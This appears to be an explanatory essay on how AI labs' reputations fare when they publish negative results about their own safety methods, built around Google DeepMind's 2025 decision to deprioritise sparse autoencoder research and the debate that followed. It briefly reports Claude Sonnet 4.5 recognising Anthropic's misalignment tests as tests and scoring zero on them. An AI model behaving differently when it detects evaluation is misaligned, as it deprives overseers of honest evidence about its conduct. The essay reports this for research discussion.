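# Reputational effects when AI labs publish negative results on their own safety research

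## What counts as an AI lab refuting its own safety agenda?

On 26 March 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, posted the team's research update *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote it, had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for reading the inner workings of language models. They reported that a much simpler method beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and that they would put less effort into SAEs for the time being.

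When a lab refutes its own safety agenda, the effect on its reputation is unclear. Readers may trust the lab more because it volunteered bad news, or they may conclude that it spent a lot of money and talent on a mistake.

The labs that build the most capable AI systems also research ways to make them safe. A safety agenda is a line of this research that a lab pursues and publicly defends. Because the labs own the models, outsiders often cannot repeat the work and must decide how far to trust the lab's account. A negative result is a finding that a method did not do what its backers hoped or did no better than a simpler alternative. Labs have an obvious motive to publish good news about safety, but their motive for publishing negative results is harder to see.

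### Sparse autoencoders and how to test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. The list carries information about the text, but researchers can't read that information directly because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things.

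A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope each one stands for a single concept. Imagine a model with only two activations and a dictionary of three latents: "cooking", which points along (1, 0), "locks", along (0, 1), and "polite request", along (0.6, 0.8). If a prompt produces the activations (3, 4), the autoencoder can replace those two hard-to-interpret numbers with 5 units of "polite request" and none of the others, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Real dictionaries are far larger. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) worked with SAEs of roughly 16,000 to a million latents. Real SAEs also lose some information in the rewriting, unlike the one in this example.

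Nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE's dictionary is correct. Researchers can instead test SAEs on a downstream task, which is a practical job that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. If SAEs find real concepts, they ought to help with that task.

The standard tool for that job is a linear probe. A researcher collects requests, labels each one harmful or harmless, and fits one weight to each activation. With weights of −1 and 2, the prompt above would score −3 + 8 = 5, and a high score means "probably harmful". An SAE probe works the same way but takes latents as its inputs, often only the handful that differ most between the harmful and harmless examples. The linear probe is the baseline, the simpler method that the SAE must beat to be worth using. Almost any method looks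 good against a weak baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team as the probing paper, describes being fooled by this repeatedly. SAEs looked promising until the team worked harder on the baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. Across 113 datasets, adding SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, the probe orders three correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

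A probe can reach a perfect AUROC of 1 without detecting harm if, for example, every harmless request in the training data begins with "please" and no harmful one does. New requests from the same source will not expose the problem, but harmful requests that begin with "please" will. Testing on data that differ in kind from the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) testing. Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can pick up: noise, which is specific to the training examples; spurious correlations, like the "please", which hold for new examples of the same kind but not elsewhere; and true signal, which holds in both settings. They had expected SAEs to do especially well on OOD tests, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

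### Three conditions and some cases that miss them

A publication counts as a self-refutation only if the lab had backed the method, either by developing it or by promoting it as a route to safer AI. The lab's own staff must also report publicly that the method fell short.

DeepMind's update meets all three. In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team had named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The team had also released Gemma Scope, a suite of trained SAEs, for others to use. The March 2025 update had eight authors, all members of the team, and the post linked to DeepMind's safety research blog. It was a set of informal research notes, not a corporate statement, but for the purposes of this section, a team that writes under its company's name on its company's blog is speaking for the lab.

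"Refutation" is a strong word, because Smith and colleagues expressly denied that SAEs were useless. But they gave up the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability, and that hope had justified the size of the investment.

A lab can refute its own agenda without admitting an error. In psychology, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) used a stricter standard in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, which invited researchers to disown their own published findings. The study had to report a novel empirical finding, the author had to have lost confidence in its central result, the main reason had to be a flaw in theory or method, and the author had to take responsibility for it. They turned away authors who had changed their minds only because other people's replications failed. DeepMind's update would not have qualified, because the team retracted no earlier paper and relied partly on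 negative results from other groups. It reported that a research approach had not worked out, which is less shameful than a botched analysis, so findings about scientists who admit mistakes may apply only partly to AI labs.

**An outsider's failed replication.** Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, with representations of candidate rhyme words active at the line break, before the model writes the line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same planning in four small open models. He could steer the rhyme only from a position right next to the rhyming word. When he replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a different poem, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Jacopin called this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which is reasonable because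 his models were hundreds of times smaller than Anthropic's and he used a different method to find the relevant features. Even a clear failure to replicate would have taught readers nothing about Anthropic's candour, because Anthropic conceded nothing. The same is true of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

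The probing paper by Kantamneni and colleagues is harder to classify. Its two lead authors were at MIT, but two co-authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, were on the DeepMind team. It is probably best treated as outside work done with help from the lab. The DeepMind team published its own findings a few weeks later.

Reporting that a model misbehaves does not by itself refute a lab's safety agenda. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour because it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the difference between the model's activations for "you're in a test" and for "you are talking to a real user", and could then resume testing. The episode was embarrassing for the product but a success for a simple interpretability method. It would become a self-refutation only if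 Anthropic went on to say that its test suite, itself a safety method, did not work. The distinction is a fine one, and system cards (the safety documents that labs publish with new models) often come close to such an admission.

A lab can also change direction quietly. If the DeepMind team had stopped working on SAEs without saying so, outsiders would have noticed fewer papers and perhaps guessed why. This may well be what usually happens. Rohrer and colleagues surveyed 316 scientists, of whom 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and only 17% of those cases were on the public record. The sample was not representative and included hardly anyone from industry, but if labs behave at all similarly, public self-refutations are a small and self-selected group.

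When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A pledge concerns a company's conduct, so the company can abandon it without learning anything about whether a safety method works, and critics will accuse it of bad faith rather than bad research.

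### Whose reputation, and in whose eyes

"The lab's reputation" conflates several reputations. The individual authors may be known for care and honesty. Their team has a record of choosing good problems. The company needs people to believe what it says about its products. The method has a reputation for usefulness, and so does the research field, which no single company owns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), for example, which catalogues the field's unsolved questions, was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and independent research groups.

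One report can improve its authors' reputation while damaging that of their method or field. In the comments on DeepMind's update, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks thanked the team for its experiments and called them valuable, but argued that they exposed the limits of interpretability in general more than those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On that reading, the team's reputation improves, that of SAEs suffers fairly little, and the field's suffers more. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) also shifted the damage to the field. Its newsletter edition opened by stating, inaccurately, that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, while the edition on the AI Frontiers website correctly said that DeepMind's researchers were deprioritising SAEs.

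A negative result can also damage another company's reputation. Anthropic had promoted SAEs at least as prominently as DeepMind had, so it shared the damage when DeepMind's researchers lowered their assessment of the method, while any credit for candour went to those researchers.

Audiences differ in what they can check and how they respond. Other researchers can read the AUROC figures and argue about the baseline. Rival labs have to decide whether to reassign their own researchers, and they may welcome the comparison. Funders and recruits decide where to put their money and careers, often based on a summary. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* reports that people told its writer SAEs "don't work", implying that he should change subjects, which he thought was an overcorrection. DeepMind had a direct stake in such conversations because it had advertised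 for interpretability researchers only a month before the update. Journalists and policymakers are even further from the research, and few of them will distinguish SAEs from interpretability as a whole.

### Two hypotheses that could turn out false

The optimistic hypothesis is that a lab gains credibility by refuting itself, so that some audience believes its other claims more than if it had kept quiet. Rohrer and colleagues suggest this might happen because admitting a failure is damaging, or at least feels damaging, so an admission can be a credible sign that the researcher cares about getting the record right. They also describe the opposite fear, that one admission will discredit everything else the researcher has published.

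Thanks and upvotes are poor evidence for a credibility gain, because they take almost no effort and reward only the post itself. Better evidence would be an outsider citing the admission as a reason to believe something else from the same lab, such as a later positive result or a safety assessment of a new model. Recruits citing it as a reason for joining would also count, as would a survey of the same people, with the same questions, before and after the admission. If readers praise the post but are just as suspicious of the lab's next claim as they were before, the hypothesis is false for that audience.

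The pessimistic hypothesis is that critics or rivals will cite a lab's self-refutation as proof that nobody should have funded or pursued the research, and that others will act on this argument. It is false if critics ignore the admission, or if they use it but budgets, hiring and the choice of research topics don't change. Both hypotheses can be true at once, since an engineer may trust DeepMind more while a funder gives up on SAEs.

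Whether the charge is fair depends on what the lab could have known at the time. A sensible bet can lose, and the probing researchers maintained that a rigorous negative result is a contribution in its own right. The charge is stronger when an easy test was available early and nobody ran it. Critics can cite Nanda's account of his own team, which had linear probes available throughout. He said that he did not learn much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its SAEs by mediocre metrics, and that progress came once it asked what the technique could do.

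Timing makes either hypothesis hard to test. *EIS XIII*, an outside researcher's May 2024 critique of Anthropic's SAE research, had already objected that nobody had shown SAEs to be competitive on practical safety tasks. The probing paper also came out shortly before DeepMind's update. Some of the decline in SAEs' standing after March 2025 would therefore have happened without that update. The useful comparison is between reactions to outsiders' reports of the problem and reactions to DeepMind's.

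## What did Google DeepMind report about sparse autoencoders?

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, it was largely testing its own work. The team had put much of its effort in 2024 into designing better SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight SAE architectures that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024. Rajamanoharan, of the DeepMind team, was first author of the papers on two of them (Gated and JumpReLU), and Nanda co-wrote the papers on two more. The team also released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, which let outsiders study SAEs without training their own.

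Researchers mostly judged a new SAE design by its sparsity and reconstruction error. Sparsity measures how few latents are active at a time, and reconstruction error measures how much of the original activations is lost when the SAE rebuilds them from those latents. There is a trade-off between the two, because an SAE that may use more latents can copy the activations more closely. A design counted as an improvement if it had a lower error at the same sparsity. This was easy to measure, but nobody knew what a lower error implied about what SAEs were good for.

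For their March 2025 update, Smith and colleagues wanted a more direct test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model is faking its good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. So they looked for a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs plausibly had an edge. They would have been encouraged to keep refining the technique even if an SAE only came close to the baseline, as long as it did something non-trivially different.

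### The harmful-intent experiment

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The label describes what the user wants, regardless of how the model responds. A request for help with a crime is still labelled "harmful" if the user adds a jailbreak (text designed to get around the model's refusals) and the model complies.

For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. It then made the task harder by disguising some harmful requests with jailbreaks and by adding prompts that put alarming text inside a harmless instruction, such as a request to count the text's words. A probe that detected only violent vocabulary would misclassify these harmless prompts.

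The out-of-distribution (OOD) set used different source prompts, jailbreaks and harmless wrappers from the training set. The training data contained four jailbreaks, and the OOD data contained two new ones. With the harmless wrappers, the model had to count words or ignore one numbered instruction in the training set, and repeat the text in capitals or suggest synonyms in the OOD set. Where the team had jailbreaks of varying strength, it put the weaker ones in the training data so that the probes would have to generalise to stronger ones. The final dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples (new prompts of the same kind as the training data) and 3,850 OOD examples.

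All the probes used the model's activations at layer 20, where the team got its most reliable results. The baseline was a dense linear probe, which can put a weight on every activation. The team compared it with probes that used a single SAE latent and sparse probes that used 2 to 50 latents. The team chose latents either by taking those whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, or by running a regression that pushes most weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results.

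The dense linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set, although the best one came close to the linear probe in some OOD comparisons. Five latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the sparse probes fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse on the OOD set, where the team had expected them to do especially well.

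Smith and colleagues first suspected that their SAEs were at fault. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted to look like user prompts, without any of the model's replies. So the team trained new SAEs on real chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. Further variations, such as resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning or adding the probe's prompts to the data, made no significant difference. The team found this curious and wondered whether their setup was too noisy to detect a difference.

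In a separate test, the team measured the information an SAE discards. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents, and compared it with a probe trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on familiar test data | Loss on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
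| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, like the other results, the linear probe's OOD score falls from about 0.999 to about 0.95. It would then misorder roughly one pair of prompts in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The loss from the missing information was very small on familiar prompts and about 27 times as large on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues called the OOD loss significant in their summary and slight in their discussion. Either word is defensible, since 0.95 is a good score but clearly lower than 0.999.

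The baseline scored 0.999, so no SAE could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The experiment is good evidence that these SAEs added nothing to this detector, but it could not show whether SAEs have an advantage on tasks where linear probes struggle.

### What SAEs were useful for

The SAEs were useful once, before the main comparison, when they helped the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that the harmless set included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

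The cleaning also helped the linear probe, which complicates the main result. Without it, the probe would presumably have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. They were less sure that they had needed SAEs to find the problem. They doubted they would have noticed it using linear probes alone, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest.

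### Why the prediction failed

Smith and colleagues had assumed that "harmful intent" is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would give each concept its own latent or small cluster of latents. They later offered four explanations for why the sparse probes had generalised worse instead of better.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would fail to capture it with only a few latents, which would be a fundamental problem for SAEs if safety work depends on such concepts. The failure could also mean only that "harmful" is a fuzzy label that depends on the values of whoever compiled the data, but then it is surprising that linear probes generalised so well.

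The concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned its components messily. Or the SAE's dictionary may be missing some components, so the probe has to approximate them with the available latents.

Finally, an SAE may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones. If every harmless training prompt begins with "please", a sparse probe may well use a latent for "please" to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones.

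The explanations have different consequences for the method. Better training could fix messy or missing latents, but not a concept that has no simple description in the model's own terms. If accidental patterns caused the trouble, researchers could delete the suspicious latents by hand, but the team had in effect already done that by cleaning the data. Smith and colleagues guessed that several explanations were true at once.

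The probe in the reconstruction test could use every latent, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain its out-of-distribution loss. Some useful information must have been missing from the reconstruction, which suggests that incomplete dictionaries were at least part of the problem. It is unclear how much of the sparse probes' failure this explains.

The authors also lost confidence in the argument behind their prediction, saying that in hindsight they were much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data. If it shouldn't, the experiment counts more against a theory about sparse probes than against SAEs, and critics of the post took up this point.

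### The parallel study

The DeepMind experiment covered a single task that was easy for linear probes, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 tasks and looked for conditions in which ordinary probes have trouble.

They called their method the "quiver of arrows". It tests whether a practitioner who already has several good methods would gain by adding SAE probes. The practitioner tries everything, picks whichever method scores best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. If the best ordinary method scores 0.90 in validation and an SAE probe scores 0.91, the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If that probe then scores 0.87 on the test data, where the ordinary method would have scored 0.89, adding SAE probes has lowered the test score by 0.02. This guards against the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

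The ordinary toolkit had five methods, including the standard linear probe and a small neural network. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with out-of-distribution test examples, the linear probe did better than the SAE probe.

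In one of those eight, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", had suggested something more general than an English expression.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether accidental patterns caused the failure. They asked a language model to rank latents by relevance and dropped those that looked spurious. This raised the OOD score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the scores had fallen when the test data changed. They concluded that spurious latents were not the main reason for the failure, which is evidence against the last of the DeepMind team's four explanations, at least on these tasks.

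The study also revisited a positive result from Anthropic, whose researchers had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines at detecting biology-related misuse. When probes read only the last word or word fragment of a prompt, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, as Anthropic's had, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baseline had an equally good way to use the whole prompt. Anthropic had tested only one dataset, so SAE probes may really have been better on it, but a weak baseline could also explain the result.

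The most uncomfortable finding for the DeepMind team may have been about architectures. The researchers ran the same tests on all eight designs, including those that team members had invented, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that better reconstruction did not seem to have improved probing. It also called the results "substantially more negative" than those the two lead authors had published a few months earlier.

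The researchers acknowledged that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also used the same layer of the model for every task. They chose that layer because the baselines did best there, which may have favoured the baselines somewhat.

The paper passed peer review and appeared at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but it is not independent confirmation of DeepMind's result, because Nanda was its primary senior author and Rajamanoharan advised the project and edited the text. Its main experiments also used the same model, layer and Gemma Scope SAEs as DeepMind's, although the researchers repeated the core tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another group. Smith and colleagues attributed their change of mind partly to "parallel external work" and named three studies with negative results,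 on probing, unlearning and steering. Arthur Conmy, who was on the DeepMind team, co-wrote the unlearning study, so team members worked on at least two of the three. They also cited Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, which had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

### What the team conceded in March

The team deprioritised "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, but only "for the moment". It would still use SAEs where they helped. It planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. It could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems of SAEs or if it found an especially promising direction.

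Smith and colleagues no longer believed that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to interpret. They thought SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon and that they "plausibly never will be". They extended this view to related techniques, including transcoders and crosscoders, which build on the same idea of a sparse dictionary.

The authors were much more tentative about wasted investment. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, now that hopes of SAEs transforming interpretability were fading, but didn't estimate the right amount. In the same passage, they denied that everyone should stop working on SAEs, which they expected to remain good for exploring mysterious model behaviour. They wanted future research to focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding and fixing the flaws that hurt SAEs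 in practice.

The team found the results of the harmful-intent experiment "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". In an exchange on X that Marks copied into the comments, Nanda said he had changed his mind because of several failures on practical tasks, a growing list of technical defects, and successes that were mostly niche or contrived. He said that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. He admitted that it was awkward to announce a broad change of view together with one experiment that had contributed to it, especially as the experiment was the more emotionally salient of the two. Conmy, a co-author, went further than the post and said that he had lowered his expectations of interpretability in general.

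In the post, Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes detected harmful intent given how little compute they need, and suggested that developers could already use them to monitor frontier models. That summer, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes". The lab could therefore recommend an alternative when it reported the failure.

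The post was cautiously worded and still had "TODO" notes where links should have been. Much of it covered ordinary SAE engineering, including a way to suppress latents that fire too often, which the team had not tried on practical tasks. One author explained in the comments that they would have checked this idea further if they had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to release it than not.

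### The wider pivot in December

At the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team published a strategy essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In it, the team announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to understand a neural network more or less completely. It would now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, try the simplest methods first, and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. The harmful-intent experiment had been one such test.

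The team gave several reasons. More capable models now showed behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they were being tested. Existing techniques worked poorly on large models that use tools and reason at length. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, both in its own work and in other people's.

The essay used SAEs as a case study, and in it the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors". It said its progress in 2024 had been much slower than it could have been, because it had measured itself by reconstruction and sparsity instead of by proxy tasks. Nine months earlier, in March, Smith and colleagues had advised the field to stop concentrating on those metrics, but the team had not described its own focus on them as a mistake.

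Google DeepMind's judgement about investment also became firmer between March and December. In December, it said it had deprioritised SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. It had only speculated about this in March, at the end of an argument.

In the essay, the DeepMind team called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things that researchers were not looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about. The team thought researchers who already know what they want to study would do better to build a dataset for it. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reinforced this view, because SAEs did no better than the simple subtraction that kept the model from recognising its safety tests. The team said that a year earlier it would have expected SAEs to make this kind of work easier. It also noted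 a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

The team called reverse-engineering one bet among several, said it could not rule out success with more time and investment, and did not ask anyone else to give up on it. It answered "Maybe?" to the objection that it was just giving up, and granted that in a strictly technical sense it was abandoning the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It denied that it had changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and said it had a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check that, but the team pointed out that researchers outside the big AI companies had argued for much the same approach.

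The Google DeepMind team thanked Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, for being right about many of these points well before the rest of the team, and listed others who had made them earlier, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt. This is generous, and it is also an admission that the argument for testing SAEs on practical tasks was available while the team was still improving SAE reconstruction scores.

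### Three statements and their wording

Nanda presented the new strategy in a conference talk that he said was the day after the essay came out. He made the same points as in the essay, but in much rougher language. He said SAEs had done worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" on tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, but were "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses.

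His harshest remark concerned the Sonnet 4.5 case. He recalled that the field had long been excited about ambitious reverse-engineering and near-complete understanding, then said "that was all basically fucking useless". In the next sentence, he explained that the simple subtraction had worked instead. In context, he most likely meant that the ambitious methods had been no use for that problem. Someone who saw only the quotation would think he was dismissing a whole research programme, a much stronger claim than any in the essay.

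The forum post has the data, the competing explanations and the most hedging, and it went to specialists who could argue about all three. The essay has little new data, but in it the team accepts blame and addresses researchers who were deciding what to work on next. The talk is the shortest and easiest to quote, and has the strongest language and the least evidence. The researchers themselves made all three statements, and the only peer-reviewed version of the negative findings was the MIT-led paper.

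## How did other researchers respond to DeepMind's admission?

Researchers who knew the subject mostly welcomed the March 2025 post and then argued with it. The team had published it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share informal work, and a moderator there chose to feature it. The moderator liked that the team had reported negative results, explained a deeper change of strategy in response, and seemed "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update". The moderator would have been keen to feature the post even without that calibration.

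Featuring the post also widened its audience. LessWrong's "Curated & Popular" audio feed includes a narration of every featured post, so people who would not read the technical results could still hear that DeepMind was deprioritising SAEs.

LessWrong readers were an easy audience to please because they tend to admire people who change their minds in public, and many already knew and trusted Nanda. We also can't tell from their praise whether DeepMind's standing was higher than it would have been if the lab had dropped SAEs silently, since there would then have been no post or comments to compare.

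Some of the praise came from people who were also promoting their own work. One commenter applauded the "honest look at where SAEs fall short" and then pitched a project in which language models would organise debates between people, with no attempt to interpret the models' internals. Another said they had never understood the SAE literature and linked to their own alternative.

One commenter had compared similar methods in 2023 and found that a very simple technique, subtracting the average activations for one group of prompts from the average for another, worked well both for detecting a concept and for steering a model. The finding had appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter now thought it should have had more attention. The field benefits if admissions like DeepMind's encourage other people to draw attention to results they had neglected, although this is a single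 example.

The post's caveats also protected its authors from criticism. One reader objected that their new penalty on latents that fire too often was unprincipled and might break up meaningful latents into smaller ones. The reader then noticed that Smith and colleagues had raised the same problems in the post, and apologised for missing the passage. But no commenter cited the admission as a reason to believe any of DeepMind's other claims.

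LessWrong votes are also inconclusive. On Nanda's page, the December 2025 essay announcing the wider pivot had 133 points by 13 December, twelve days after it came out. A July post on how narrow training can make a model misbehave more broadly had the same score, so readers didn't obviously reward the essay for self-criticism. But they did argue about it more, leaving 35 comments, the most of any of the 20 posts listed on the page since mid-June.

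### The argument over what had failed

The most detailed response to the March post was an exchange on X between Tom McGrath, Marks, Nanda and Conmy. McGrath worked at Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, and Marks worked at Anthropic.

McGrath was confused by the decision to deprioritise "fundamental SAE research". He preferred to talk about "interpreter models", because he cared about the goal and not the details of the method. He was excited by unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds structure in unlabelled data. He thought this was the only way to learn something new about a model. A linear probe, by contrast, can only detect what its labels describe.

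Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. He still thought the first was promising, but it was a weaker claim on its own, and his team had tested the other two.

Marks was glad that the DeepMind team had done the experiments, but he thought it had drawn the wrong lesson from them. Even if an SAE were perfect, with every latent standing for a concept that people can understand and nothing left out, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of those latents might still generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the team had tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small number of sensible concepts. This might have been true, though he found the arguments for it fairly weak, and it isn't fundamentally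 a claim about SAEs or even about neural networks.

His objection holds for the main experiment, in which the probes could use only a few latents. The team's reconstruction test had no such limit, so it still provided some evidence against the hope of a complete decomposition.

Nanda pointed to the other failures behind his change of mind, but he also defended the experiment as a fair test of usefulness. He argued that developers want to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can detect it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs. He would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent was not a true concept or the SAEs were bad.

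Marks then asked what researchers should conclude when a simple baseline matches or beats an SAE. He thought the result could show both that the SAE's achievement was less impressive than it had seemed and that fewer tasks need interpretability at all. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. If it is another interpretability method, that method gets the credit instead of SAEs, and the field loses little. The result counts against the whole field when the baseline has nothing to do with interpretability. Marks thought this was true of most linear probes, because someone who uses a probe only to sort prompts learns nothing about how the model works.

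Marks applied the same standard to his own research. In his team's auditing game, researchers tried to discover a goal that their colleagues had hidden in a model, and searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. He had also helped develop SHIFT, a method for making a classifier ignore a misleading clue by switching off the SAE latents that a person judges to be related to it. The test was to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it read biographies. Marks agreed with a critic who showed that deleting the gendered words worked just as well. He said this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, although he still believed in the idea behind it.

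Conmy agreed with most of this. Since the first experiments for the post, he had moved away from mechanistic interpretability towards evaluations and other work on model internals. He thought SAEs were still delivering too little for what the field had invested in them, even counting some promising results published that same day on cross-layer transcoders, a related technique. He said there were still "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would contribute anything substantial to safety that other methods couldn't.

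Marks replied that a fair experiment would have a person look at the latents in a probe and use their own understanding to approve some and reject others. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar with a language model instead of a person, and discarding the suspicious latents had helped only a little. A human judge might do better, but the result gives little reason to think that Marks's version would have reversed the DeepMind team's conclusion.

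### What Marks conceded

On LessWrong, a commenter who was evidently on the DeepMind team suggested viewing SAEs more modestly, as akin to older techniques such as clustering, which sorts data into groups without predefined categories. Such techniques are good for a first look at unfamiliar data, but they are unreliable and often draw boundaries where a person wouldn't. Once a researcher has a definite hypothesis, a method that uses labelled examples will probably do better. The commenter thought SAEs could still suggest hypotheses, but wasn't sure they did this better than methods that use fewer resources and don't look inside the model.

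Marks agreed with most of this and conceded that he hadn't appreciated how many people, perhaps most, had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model is computing. He accepted that these people "probably do have a big update to make".

He didn't count himself among them. He had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should already be useful, and he had always treated SAEs as a kind of sophisticated clustering. So he could accept nearly everything in the post without changing his plans. The admission was a much more serious blow to researchers who had hoped for a complete account of a model than to those who had only wanted a useful tool.

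One remaining disagreement was about where the value of interpretability lies. Marks guessed that only about 35% of it came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and he suspected Nanda's team would put the figure much higher. He thought most of the value came from cases where researchers know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model that says what it believes to be true and a model that says what it expects people to believe may give identical answers on all the available data. Another commenter doubted this would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating the right data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

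Everyone involved had something at stake, but they didn't simply defend their interests. McGrath's company depended on interpretability, Marks had built his own methods on SAEs, and Nanda and Conmy were discussing their own post. Marks defended SAEs by conceding more about interpretability as a whole, and Conmy was more pessimistic than the post he had helped write. When Marks accused interpretability researchers of "bad judgement" in choosing practical tasks, Nanda agreed that the choices could be much better and asked for suggestions. None of them accused the team of hiding or misreporting results. However, Marks and Nanda already knew each other's work well and had corresponded privately about it, so Marks probably trusted the team before he read the post.

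### Was the test unfair to SAEs?

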